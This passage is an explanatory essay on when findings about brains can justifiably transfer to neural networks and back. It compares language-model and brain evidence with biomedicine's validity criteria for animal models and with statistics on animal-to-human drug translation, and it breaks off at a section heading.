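# When findings about brains can justifiably transfer to neural networks and back

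## What is being claimed when a finding about brains is applied to a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as on-off switches that could compute together, which laid the groundwork for many of the networks behind today's AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Neuroscientists now use networks as working models of the brain. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) defends this approach on the ground that a network can perform a realistic task and still leave its inner workings open to study. AI researchers, in turn, borrow concepts and experiments from brain science to find out how their own systems work.

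Both habits depend on a transfer, which means concluding that something found in one system, the source, also holds in another, the target. Biomedical researchers make a transfer whenever they treat a result in mice as a reason to treat people, and they have criteria for deciding when an animal is a suitable substitute.

One example of a transfer from brain to network is the localizer, a procedure neuroscientists use to find the parts of a person's brain that respond selectively to language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that researchers applied it to 18 language models and found language-selective units. Switching those units off reduced performance on language tests far more than switching off random units.

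In the other direction, language models learn language by predicting the next word, and many researchers think that human listeners predict upcoming words too. Part of the evidence is brain activity that seems to anticipate a word before the listener hears it. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* argues that this activity may only be a response to the words already heard, because neighbouring words in natural speech are correlated.

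### Language models and brain recordings

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lookup ignores position. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) points out that "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" therefore yield the same lists, so the model can distinguish the two events only through later processing. That processing happens in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads mix information from other words into each word's list, in proportions that the model computes anew for every sentence. The layer then transforms the result with further arithmetic and passes it to the next layer. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activity there, and each place in the list is a unit. *Do Large Language Models know who did what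 to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among older models, GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 768 units and the version of Llama 2 used in the study has 32 layers of 4,096.

The strengths of the connections, called weights, start out random. During training the model works through a great deal of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

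$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the set of weights. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The formula has no term for subjects, verbs or meaning, so any grammar the model learns is learned because it helps predict the next token.

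No instrument gives a comparable view of a living human brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood flow, which trail the firing of neurons by several seconds. It also averages over many cells. In one fMRI study of sentence meaning, each of the small regions the researchers mapped held roughly one million neurons, Yale Scientific reported. Electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) pick up electrical signals directly and within milliseconds, but only where a surgeon has placed them, in patients who need the operation anyway, usually for epilepsy. *Decoding words during sentence production* used ECoG recordings to follow, moment by moment, which noun a speaker was producing in a sentence like "Frankenstein is being hit by Dracula".

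Any comparison between a brain and a neural network rests on very uneven evidence. A researcher with access to a network's weights can measure every unit exactly, switch any of them off and run the same sentence again. Brain recordings give her only a blurred or patchy sample, and she can rarely intervene in the brain at all.

### Four grades of claim

The claim that a language model processes sentences as the brain does can mean several things, which fall into four grades and need different evidence.

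| Claim | What has to be true | Example: "the dog bit the child" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The network's activity allows a prediction of brain activity | A formula turns the network's numbers for the sentence into a fair estimate of the reader's brain recording |
| Representation | The two systems organise the same information in a similar way | In both, "the child was bitten by the dog" lies close to the original and "the child bit the dog" lies further off |
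| Mechanism | The two systems produce a behaviour through corresponding parts and steps | Both use the verb and the word order to give each noun its role, in matching stages |
| Intervention | The same kind of change made to both systems has the same kind of effect | Disabling the part that assigns roles makes both confuse the biter with the bitten |

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) divides the evidence in a similar but not identical way, and argues that evidence at one level cannot substitute for evidence at another. The task of working out who did what to whom illustrates why. It requires identifying the agent (the doer) and the patient (the one acted on), and noun order alone is not enough to tell them apart because a passive sentence reverses the usual order.

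Researchers usually test whether a network predicts brain activity by fitting a linear formula from network to brain. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* estimated the signal at each electrode from the numbers for each word in one of a model's 48 layers. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) cites several studies in which language models predicted brain activity better than fixed word lists that ignore context. But ordinary sentences differ mostly in their words, so a formula can predict brain activity fairly well from the words alone.

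Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences in six groups, using much the same words within each group and often swapping the roles. One group starts from a cameraman who brings equipment to a director. Thirty people read the sentences in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers tested whether pairs of sentences that evoked similar brain activity also evoked similar activity in various models. Over all 5,778 pairs, every main type of model matched the brain to some degree. The researchers then looked only at the 918 pairs from within the groups, where the words overlap and the sentences differ mainly in structure. On these pairs, five transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had an average correlation with the brain of −0.045. So a network can predict recordings of people reading ordinary text while organising information about sentence structure differently from the brain.

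There is also some reason to doubt the scans. On the same 918 pairs, people's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning had a correlation close to zero with the brain data. This surprised the researchers, and it may mean that fMRI misses a good part of what readers understand. However, Denning and colleagues reached a similar result without a scanner, by comparing four language models with human ratings. People judged an active sentence and its passive version to be closer in meaning than two sentences with the same grammar but opposite roles. The internal representations of all four models showed the reverse order.

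Those four models are small and old, and newer ones certainly carry the relevant information. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found that a simple classifier could identify the subject, verb and object from the activity of Qwen3-8B and two other recent models with high accuracy. However, their sentences all followed one active-voice template, so word position alone was enough to determine the roles. The representation claim also requires more than the presence of information, because it concerns how that information is arranged and how much weight it has relative to everything else.

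Quite different steps can also produce a similar arrangement. Among the main types of model in the scanner study, a hybrid designed by the researchers best matched the brain on the hard pairs. Its correlation with the brain was positive, but only 0.070. GPT-4 labels each word with its role, and the hybrid keeps a separate list of numbers for each role. The step of interest, working out who did what, therefore happens inside a separate language model by unspecified means. Even so, the hybrid's final arrangement of sentences resembles the brain's more than the transformers' arrangements do. This result gives some support to a claim about representation, but none to a claim about mechanism.

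*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) concludes that no criterion currently separates a true mechanistic correspondence from a superficial correlation, partly because the stages of language processing in the brain are so uncertain. This conclusion is probably too strong to apply to every possible experiment, but it is a fair warning about correlations.

Even if a brain and a neural network share a mechanism, the same intervention may affect them differently, because its effect also depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a reader and a network use the same grammatical steps to work out who did what to whom in a sentence, and some damage disables those steps in both. Asked who bit whom, the reader can still usually answer correctly from the knowledge that dogs bite children more often than children bite dogs. A network with no such fallback will fail.

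A finding can fail to transfer even between closely related models. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four language models on the same text, with the same design but different depths and widths, and then disabled the neurons that responded selectively to agents. This hurt performance in the small models but improved it in the large ones. The mechanism may itself have changed with size, so these may not be two responses from the same mechanism. Still, the effect of disabling agent neurons differed across models that were all tiny by current standards, the largest having only 57 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in its layers.

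For many practical purposes, the intervention claim is the one that matters. *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, a 2023 xcorr blog post written with neural engineering in mind, sets the goal of using virtual lesions in a network to predict how a real brain will react to real ones, and notes that no score for this existed yet.

### Marr's three levels

A scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 helps to place these claims. Marr held that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is the representations it uses to solve the problem and the steps it performs on them. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A cash register, for example, solves addition problems. It may do so by adding digits and carrying, and it may perform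 those steps with gears or a chip. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models and puts both brain scans and the study of individual network units at the implementation level.

A prediction claim uses measurements from the implementation level but does not imply that the brain and the network are alike at any of the three levels. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) gives an example. Language models that had processed only written text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which handles the sounds of speech, because words with more letters tend to have more sounds. When Toneva's team disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict this activity.

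Representation claims belong to the algorithmic level, but they leave out the steps that operate on the representations. Mechanism claims cover both. They reach the implementation level only if the corresponding parts are physical, such as a patch of cortex and a set of units. Even then, the correspondence should not be expected to be fine-grained, since according to Quanta Magazine it takes five to eight layers of artificial units to reach the complexity of a single biological neuron. An intervention claim spans the levels because the change is made in the tissue or the units and the effect appears in behaviour, so a difference anywhere in between could break the parallel.

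None of the four grades sits at the computational level, yet people are often tempted to assume them from a shared task. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar their sentences were, its ratings on the hard pairs correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any measure they took from a model's internal activity. Behaviour agreed well with people's even though internal agreement was poor. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss this problem in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics. One critic, Resnik, gives the example that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a supply of sharks with easily studied brains. That is right, but the scientists would get hypotheses that they would then have to test on dolphins.

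The task may not be quite the same either. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. A person who can count to 30 can also count to 29. GPT-4's training to predict text affected its counting, even though how often a number appears in text has no bearing on the right answer.

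### Two meanings of "alignment"

Much of this literature calls any measured similarity between a network's activity and brain recordings "alignment" or "brain alignment", as in the title *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. Jia reserves the word for similarities that pass a series of demanding tests. In AI safety, however, alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Denning and colleagues come close to this sense when they describe training a model with human feedback so that its output matches people's preferences. Success at one kind of alignment implies nothing about the other. Human brains closely resemble one another, yet people can still have bad intentions. "Brain match" is a safer name for the similarity because it keeps "alignment" for the AI safety sense.

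The term "model organism" needs the same care. Toneva uses it for a network that neuroscientists study as they would a mouse or a fruit fly, while AI safety researchers also use it for networks they have deliberately trained to misbehave.

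## How does biomedicine decide whether an animal can stand in for a human?

Researchers usually test a new drug on animals before giving it to patients, so they have to decide which animals are worth testing it on. Psychiatry is a good example of how they decide, because a rat cannot report that it feels hopeless, and researchers who study depression in rats have had to spell out what else would count as evidence.

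Belzung and Lemoine's *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (2011) traces the history back to 1964, when Janssen listed eight requirements for a good drug-screening procedure, including speed and simplicity. None concerned a human illness. Five years later, McKinney and Bunney made the first explicit attempt to describe a good animal model of depression. They said the animal's symptoms should be reasonably analogous to a depressed person's, and treatments that work in people should reverse them. The behavioural changes should also be observable and measurable, independent observers should agree on them, and other researchers should be able to reproduce the procedure.

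Later authors usually credit McKinney and Bunney with a different list, which requires the model and the illness to share a cause, a biochemistry, a set of symptoms and a response to treatment. Willner (1984) gives this list in *The validity of animal models of depression*, but Belzung and Lemoine found only symptoms and response to treatment among the original requirements. Willner rejected cause and biochemistry as tests because researchers were still arguing over both in people and could hardly check whether a rat shared them.

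In place of the list, Willner proposed three kinds of validity. Face validity is observable resemblance. A good model of depression shows several features that are specific to the disorder and occur together in some group of patients, and it shows no features that patients never have. Construct validity concerns the underlying process, and requires a theory of what is happening in the animal, a theory of the human disorder, and grounds for thinking that both describe the same process. Willner took this idea from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl had introduced it in 1955.

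For Willner, predictive validity meant success in predicting things about treatments. The model should pick out every effective antidepressant, whatever its chemical type, without picking out ineffective ones, and should rank the drugs by strength in roughly the order suggested by the doses doctors prescribe.

Researchers still use the three criteria. *Maximising translational value of the Iowa gambling task in preclinical studies*, for example, applies them to rodent versions of a human gambling task. Researchers agree less about which criterion matters most. According to Belzung and Lemoine, Geyer and Markou put predictive validity first, while Sarter and Bruno put construct validity well above the others. Part of the dispute is over what predictive validity means. Geyer and Markou include any prediction about people that a researcher draws from the animal's performance, whereas Willner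 included only responses to treatment.

### The forced swim test

In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a rat or a mouse into a tank of water it can't escape. The animal struggles at first and then floats almost without moving. When the researcher puts it back in the water later, it stops struggling much sooner. The inventors of the test took this to mean that the animal had given up hope of escaping, and named the state "behavioural despair". Giving the animal an antidepressant beforehand delays the floating.

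Willner found that the test had a fair amount of predictive validity. Antidepressants from several chemical families delayed the floating, and so did electroconvulsive shock. He also ranked the drugs by their potency in the test and by their usual dose in patients. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.58, and no other model he reviewed showed a significant correlation between them. But the test made errors in both directions. Three drugs that Willner counted as effective antidepressants had no effect in rats. One of these, clomipramine, worked in mice, perhaps because rats metabolise it differently from mice and people. Many other drugs gave false positives, including stimulants, antihistamines and opiates. Researchers could remove some of these by making the test longer, because stimulants increase movement in general and do not specifically delay the onset of floating.

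The test did worse on face validity. A floating rat looks a little like a passive, slowed-down patient, and the likeness is slightly stronger given that depressed people do especially badly on tasks that need sustained effort. But a single dose of a drug changes a rat's behaviour in the tank, while patients must take antidepressants for some time before they benefit. Repeated doses did strengthen the effect in animals, which weakens this objection. Willner concluded that the model had "some small degree of face validity".

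He found no construct validity. The argument for it relied on another procedure, learned helplessness, in which animals given shocks they cannot control later do badly at learning to escape. If floating reflected the same helpless state, animals should float more when escape is impossible, and a forced swim should make them worse at escaping in other tests. Only one study had tested the role of escape directly. Its animals floated just as much when they could escape, but the experimenters lowered the escape ladder only at the end of each three-minute trial, so the animals were trapped nearly all the time. Inescapable shocks did increase later floating, but forced swimming did not impair later escape from a water maze or from shocks.

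So the same test could help find antidepressants without anyone having shown that a floating rat is depressed in any sense. Whether this is a fault depends on the test's purpose. *Animal Models* (Maximino, Arndt and van der Staay, 2019) distinguishes screening tests, which only have to identify useful drugs, from simulations, which are supposed to reproduce a disorder. A screening test needs only predictive validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which doctors used rabbits, and later frogs, to find out whether a woman was pregnant. The test worked because the animals reacted to human hormones, so nobody had to believe that a frog was a good model of human reproduction.

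The forced swim test has lost much of its standing even as a way to find drugs. *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, a report from a meeting of experts, describes it as outdated and insufficient on its own for drug development and reward research, on the grounds that it mainly measures an animal's immediate reaction to stress.

The reasoning can also become circular. In an example from Maximino and colleagues, researchers call a behaviour "anxiety-like" because anti-anxiety drugs reduce it. Those researchers can't then cite that effect as evidence that the behaviour reflects anxiety. A researcher would make the same mistake if she called one layer of a network "brain-like" because it predicted brain recordings, and then cited those predictions as evidence that the layer worked like a brain.

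### Nine ways for an animal to resemble a patient

Belzung and Lemoine thought that Willner's scheme, especially construct validity, grouped too many different things under one name. Their scheme follows the course of an illness. An organism starts with certain genes, and early experience may make it vulnerable. Some later event, such as prolonged stress, makes it ill. The illness produces symptoms and measurable biological signs, which treatment reduces. An animal may resemble a patient at one of these points but not at the next, so Belzung and Lemoine assess each separately, using five criteria, four of which have two parts.

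| Criterion | What should be alike | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homological validity | The species; the strain within the species | A rat from a strain prone to depression-like states is a better choice than one from a resistant strain |
| Pathogenic validity | Early events that create vulnerability; later events that trigger the illness | Separation from the mother in the first two weeks of life; stress in adulthood |
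| Mechanistic validity | The cognitive or biological process behind the symptoms | Faulty control of stress hormones |
| Face validity | Behaviour; biological markers | Loss of interest in pleasure; raised stress hormones |
| Predictive validity | The effect of the trigger on the symptoms; the effect of treatment on the symptoms | Long-term stress brings the symptoms on, and long-term medication relieves them |

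By these standards the forced swim test gets a moderate mark for behaviour, since it reproduces one symptom, and a high mark for response to treatment. It fails on mechanism because it uses healthy animals. The high mark for treatment looks generous, because Belzung and Lemoine also hold that a model falls short on this point if it responds to a single dose when patients need a long course.

Mechanism and symptoms need separate assessment because a mechanism always interacts with the rest of the body. The same fault in the brain's serotonin system could therefore produce different symptoms in a rat and a person. An animal may also match humans in one respect without a demonstrated match in the other. Lactate or caffeine can bring on panic attacks in people with panic disorder, and researchers can reproduce this link in an animal while knowing little about the mechanism behind it. Conversely,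 removing a rat's olfactory bulbs, the parts of the brain that first process smells, causes changes elsewhere in the brain that resemble those in depressed patients, yet people who lose their sense of smell do not become depressed as a result.

Belzung and Lemoine also require the causes and markers to have the same meaning or function for the organism, but not to be materially the same. A cat frightens a mouse and a polar bear frightens a person, so the two threats correspond. Likewise, corticosterone in rodents corresponds to cortisol in people because each is the main stress hormone. By this standard, a neural network isn't ruled out as a model just because it contains nothing physically like a neuron. But a researcher who relies on sameness of function has to show what the function is in each system, which is usually harder than identifying a chemical.

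### Computational validity

Similar behaviour can also come from different ways of processing information. In *Computational validity*, Redish, Kepecs and colleagues (2022) argue that a finding carries over between species when the underlying strategies and mechanisms process information in similar ways, regardless of how similar the tasks look. A simple example of such a process, from *Neuroscience needs evolution*, is accumulating information until it reaches a threshold and then acting.

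The elevated plus maze is a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones. Researchers have traditionally taken a rodent's avoidance of the open arms as a sign of anxiety. *Thinking computationally in translational psychiatry* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2024) describes a simulated animal that chooses each move by estimating the best and worst outcomes that could follow. A number called the pessimism weight sets how much the worst outcome counts. With low pessimism, the simulated animal explores the open arms. With moderate pessimism, it still goes out but treats the edges as dangerous, and with high pessimism, it stays behind the walls.

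Other settings in the model could also produce avoidance, such as a weak drive to explore or a general tendency to move less. A pessimistic mouse and an incurious one might therefore spend equal time in the open arms, and a drug that reduced pessimism would presumably change only the pessimistic mouse's behaviour. Yamamori and Robinson add that, conversely, the process that produces a symptom in people may produce animal behaviour that looks nothing like the symptom.

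Despite its name, this criterion belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, because it concerns the steps of the processing and not just the problem solved. Redish and colleagues keep it separate from circuit validity, since different circuits could carry out similar computations. They also warn that individuals of one species may solve the same task in different ways, so researchers need to describe each individual's strategy as well as the task. Griffiths and Musolesi's results for models of different sizes suggest that networks may vary in this way too.

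Computational validity is a sensible requirement, but it is difficult to establish from performance alone. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* points out that many different computations can solve most learning problems. The study gave two species closely matched tasks and examined whether the same set of computations could account for how both learned, not just whether both succeeded.

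### The extrapolator's circle

Most of these criteria require knowledge of people as well as animals. To show that a mouse has the same disease mechanism as a patient, a researcher must know the mechanism in the patient, and if she knew that, she would have little need of the mouse. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with research on language models in mind. Willner had met the same problem when he found that he could not use the causes of depression to validate a model of it.

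The easiest way around the circle is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott objects that this rewards ignorance. When a field is new, nobody knows of any relevant differences between the animal and the human, so every extrapolation looks justified, and the justification weakens only as people learn more. There is also no obvious reason to start by assuming similarity rather than difference. Once a difference turns up, simple induction doesn't help the researcher decide whether part of the finding still holds.

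An animal's close evolutionary relationship to humans is not enough to show that a disease will affect it as it affects us. Green's *Animal Models of Human Disease* (2024) gives the example of chimpanzees, which share about 99% of their protein-coding DNA sequences with humans. AIDS researchers in the 1980s and 1990s had good reason to expect chimpanzees to be excellent models, but the ones they infected with HIV did not develop the symptoms seen in people. Other researchers later observed AIDS-like illness in wild chimpanzees carrying related viruses, so the difference between the species was smaller than it had seemed. Even so, nobody could have predicted the laboratory results from the 99% figure. Green cites the philosophers LaFollette and Shanks, who accept that shared ancestry can suggest mechanisms to look for but deny that it can establish that the same causes are at work.

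Another response is to treat every animal result as a hypothesis and test it in people. This is fine where possible, but researchers often use animals because they can't run the test in people.

### Comparative process tracing

Steel's solution is to compare only part of the process. Suppose that a substance X causes a disease Y through a series of stages:

$$X \rightarrow A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C \rightarrow D \rightarrow Y$$

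The researcher first works out the whole chain in an animal, where she can intervene freely. She then identifies the stages where animals and people are likely to differ in a way that would change the conclusion, and compares those stages using whatever human evidence she can get. Late stages are especially useful because differences at earlier stages can show up there. If any difference at stage B or C would also produce a difference at the later stage D, and D is alike in both species, she can infer that B and C are similar enough even though she has never observed them in people.

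This inference can still fail. Differences at B and C might cancel each other out before D, something between D and the disease might still differ, or the substance might cause the disease in people by a route that bypasses D. Comparative process tracing therefore depends on a good understanding of the chain, especially of where it tends to vary.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce. Scientists had known for decades that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats. People exposed to aflatoxins also had a higher risk of cancer, but this was only a correlation, and it would have been unethical to test the poison on people. Aflatoxins did not cause cancer in mice, so researchers had to find out whether people were more like rats or mice in this respect.

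The researchers began with metabolism, because how the body processes a compound often determines whether it causes cancer. The first phase, in which the body converts the toxin into other substances, was similar in mice, rats and humans, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice were extremely effective at making those substances harmless, while rats and humans were not.

The next stage was damage to DNA. In the liver cells of living rats, a product of the toxin attached to DNA at guanine, one of the four bases of the genetic code. Cells with these attachments, called adducts, had unusually many mutations of one type, in which an adenine-thymine pair replaces a guanine-cytosine pair. The same mutation appeared in exposed cells in laboratory dishes, including human cells and bacteria. Finally, rats given aflatoxins carried this mutation in active cancer-promoting genes, and untreated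 rats did not.

Steel concludes that the rat is a better model than the mouse for this purpose. His strongest evidence comes from the second phase of metabolism, where rats and mice differ and humans resemble rats. The type of mutation does little to distinguish the species, since it appears even in bacteria, but it does show that the later part of the process can happen in human cells once the toxin reaches their DNA.

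The human cells also formed substantially more adducts than the rat cells, which suggests that the effect in rats may be a lower bound on the effect in people. Trott objects that the rat cells were inside living rats while the human cells were in a dish, so the difference might have come from the dish and not from the species. Testing rat cells in a dish would help to settle this. Without that test, the lower bound is quite doubtful, because it depends entirely on a comparison of amounts. The choice of the rat over the mouse is safer because it depends on a large difference in how well the two rodents neutralise the toxin, although the human evidence on that point also came from cells outside the body.

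Comparisons between brains and networks have a similar problem, probably a worse one, because brain recordings are much coarser than measurements of a network. If the two look different, the instruments may be the reason. One remedy, equivalent to putting the rat cells in a dish, would be to blur the network's activity until it is as coarse as the scanner's signal before comparing the two.

Comparative process tracing escapes the circle only where researchers can observe something relevant in the target. The aflatoxin case was favourable because researchers had human cells to work with, an independent correlation in human populations, and good reason to suspect that species would differ in metabolism. Researchers do not agree on the stages of sentence comprehension in the brain, let alone on which stages are likely to differ in a network. Trott thinks that principled extrapolation is extremely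 difficult, and that many extrapolations in biology and social science are probably premature.

Steel also discusses interventions that change the system itself. His example comes from the anthropologist James Scott, who described a government irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But landowners had to harvest quickly to plant again, so they began renting combine harvesters, and the poorer villagers lost wages from field labour. Someone who understood the village economy perfectly before the project could still have been wrong about the project's effects. Further training may similarly rearrange a neural network, and a researcher who traced its mechanism beforehand would have to trace it again afterwards.

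### Specimens and representations

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a laboratory animal is, and the answer affects what can justify an inference from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy and Currie regard a laboratory rat as a specimen, meaning a sample from a wider class of organisms. The justification for extending a finding to other members of the class is background knowledge about that class, such as how closely its members are related and which mechanisms evolution has preserved across them. Ankeny and Leonelli hold instead that a model organism represents other organisms. On their account, a researcher should be able to state the model organism's scope (which species it represents) and its target (which features of those species it represents).

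A network shares no ancestor with the brain, so a researcher can't treat it as a specimen in Levy and Currie's sense. The researcher can use it only as a representation, and must justify each inference separately. Lorenzo Sartori, who develops Ankeny and Leonelli's account, argues that general assumptions about how a model relates to its target cannot establish that a particular claim is accurate. That requires a detailed mapping from specific properties of the model to specific properties of the target. Evidence that a network is a good guide to word meaning in the brain therefore doesn't show that it is a good guide to grammar.

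The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the intended scope and target of a neural network are unclear. It cites Hardalupas, who compares networks to Krogh organisms, animals that researchers choose because some unusual feature makes one problem easy to study. The standard example is the squid, chosen because its giant nerve fibre makes electrical experiments much easier, not because it generally resembles other animals. The comparison seems apt for language models, whose main attraction is that researchers can observe and alter every part of them. That makes them convenient to study but is not evidence that they resemble a brain.

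### The criteria applied to brains and networks

*A critical evaluation of dynamical systems models of bipolar disorder* turns the three classic criteria into a checklist for mathematical models. To establish predictive validity, a researcher must first find a real change, such as the start of medication, that moves patients from one pattern of symptoms to another. She must then show that a corresponding change to the model moves it between the same patterns.

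This is an intervention claim, so the word "predictive" can be misleading. When a network's activity predicts a brain recording, that supports a prediction claim, but the network has predictive validity only in Geyer and Markou's broad sense. To establish predictive validity in Willner's sense, someone has to change both systems and compare the effects. A network could predict recordings very well and lack this kind of validity, or never have been tested for it.

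The table applies each criterion to the earlier example of working out who did what to whom in "the dog bit the child". Its last row covers comparative process tracing, which is a method rather than a criterion.

| Criterion or method | What it would demand of a language model and a brain | Grade of claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity: behaviour | The model answers "who bit whom?" as people do, makes the mistakes people make, and makes none that people never make | None of the four by itself, since different processes can give the same answers |
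| Face validity: internal markers | Activity in the network varies with activity in the brain from sentence to sentence | Prediction; also representation, if both systems treat the same pairs of sentences as alike |
| Computational validity | Both systems use the same information, such as the verb and the word order, in the same steps, whichever parts carry the steps out | Representation, and the "steps" half of a mechanism claim |
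| Construct validity, in the narrower form of mechanistic validity | Particular parts of the network correspond to particular parts of the brain and do the same job at matching stages | Mechanism |
| Predictive validity in Willner's sense | Disruptions that make the network confuse the biter with the bitten do the same to people, disruptions that leave people unharmed leave the network unharmed, and stronger disruptions do more damage in both | Intervention |
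| Pathogenic validity | Training and human language learning lead to the ability by similar routes | None of the four requires it, but it would make a mechanism claim more plausible |
| Homological validity | The researcher gives reasons for choosing this network, and checks whether the finding holds in networks of other sizes and designs | All four, because it limits how widely any of them applies |
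| Comparative process tracing | The two systems are alike at the stages where a difference would overturn the conclusion | Mechanism, and the step from there to an intervention nobody can try in people |

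## How often do results in animals hold in humans, and why do they fail?

To find out how often results in animals hold in people, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) combined 122 systematic reviews in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. The reviews covered 367 treatments for 54 diseases. For each treatment, the team looked for the first animal study, the first study in people and the first randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. They also checked whether regulators had approved it.

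The main results cover only the 281 treatments that researchers first tried on animals at least ten years before the analysis, because newer treatments have had less time to reach patients.

| Type of disease | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
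| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Circulatory diseases accounted for well over half of the treatments but hardly any of the approvals. Without them the approval rate would be roughly 10%, so the 5% depends a good deal on which diseases the reviews covered. The rates for smaller groups are also unstable, since one more approval would raise the rate for cancer from 20% to 27%. Ineichen and colleagues worried most that they had found their treatments through reviews about translation from animals to people, which researchers may write more often in fields where something has already worked.

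### Why 5% approval does not mean that 95% of the findings were false

Out of every 100 treatments, about 50 had not been tried in people, 10 had reached only less rigorous human studies, and 35 had reached a randomised trial but not approval. We cannot know whether the animal results for the untried 50 would have held in people.

The others may have stopped for reasons unrelated to biology. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge points out that trials are expensive and that a newer treatment may overtake one still being tested. He adds that treatments never tested in animals often fail too. Without knowing how often those fail, it is hard to tell how much of the 95% has to do with animals.

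An animal finding can also be true but incomplete. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in animals and in people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect because the virus that causes it doesn't occur in rodents. Some of the animal experiments also came too late to predict the human results. For 49 treatments, or 31% of those with a human study to compare, the first animal experiment appeared after the first clinical trial.

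Ineichen and colleagues also report an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and people, based on 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each. For each treatment, they divided the share of clinical studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were positive, then pooled these ratios to get 0.86. Results were positive in 79% of the animal studies, 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials.

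This figure compares the overall share of positive results in animals with the share in people, so it doesn't measure how often the two agree. Lluís Montoliu, a Spanish biotechnology researcher whom the Science Media Centre also quotes, took it to mean that animal and human results agreed in 86% of cases. Suppose that five of ten treatments work only in animals and the other five work only in people. Half of the results are positive in each species, so the ratio is 1, yet the animal and human results disagree for every treatment. Ineichen and colleagues' ratio for neurological diseases was 0.99, but they themselves say that promising animal results in Alzheimer's disease and spinal cord injury have led to little in practice.

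Studies that do pair animal results with human ones don't give a single figure either. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 publications and found success rates from 0 to 100%. The publications differed in what they counted as success, and many had a high risk of bias. In one of them, animal and human results agreed for three of six treatments. In another, 16 treatments had reached a published trial, and 12 of them gave positive results there.

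### Rodent studies of acute injury

Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, followed a narrower field for longer. They collected 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of treatments for acute injuries such as burns and spinal cord damage in rats, mice and other small animals. They found evidence that the treatments in 251 of the studies (20%) had progressed to human trials. From these they identified 83 drugs with enough of a clinical record to classify.

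Only 3 of the 83 were clear successes, meaning new drugs that regulators approved for the condition the researchers had studied in animals. Another 4 were successes with complications, such as belonging to a class of drugs already in use. Regulators approved 29 for some other condition, and 15 definitely failed in trials. The remaining 32 were unapproved or approved only in certain countries.

Entwistle and colleagues' success rate of 3.6% is not comparable to Ineichen and colleagues' 5%. All 83 drugs had already reached human trials, whereas half of the treatments in the earlier analysis had not. The earlier approval rate would be about 10% if it included only treatments that reached people. Entwistle and colleagues also used a stricter definition of success.

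The four treatments that looked best were minocycline, cooling the body, erythropoietin and progesterone. They had the highest shares of animal studies leading to human trials, but all four later failed or gave inconclusive results. Progesterone had protected rodents with brain injuries in dozens of studies, but it did nothing for patients in two large trials with a total of about 2,000 participants. Repeating an experiment many times is little help if every repetition has the same flaw. Only 18% of the studies in this literature described an adequate method of randomisation, and 34% clearly had someone measure the outcome without knowing which animals had received the treatment.

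### How researchers responded to the 5% figure

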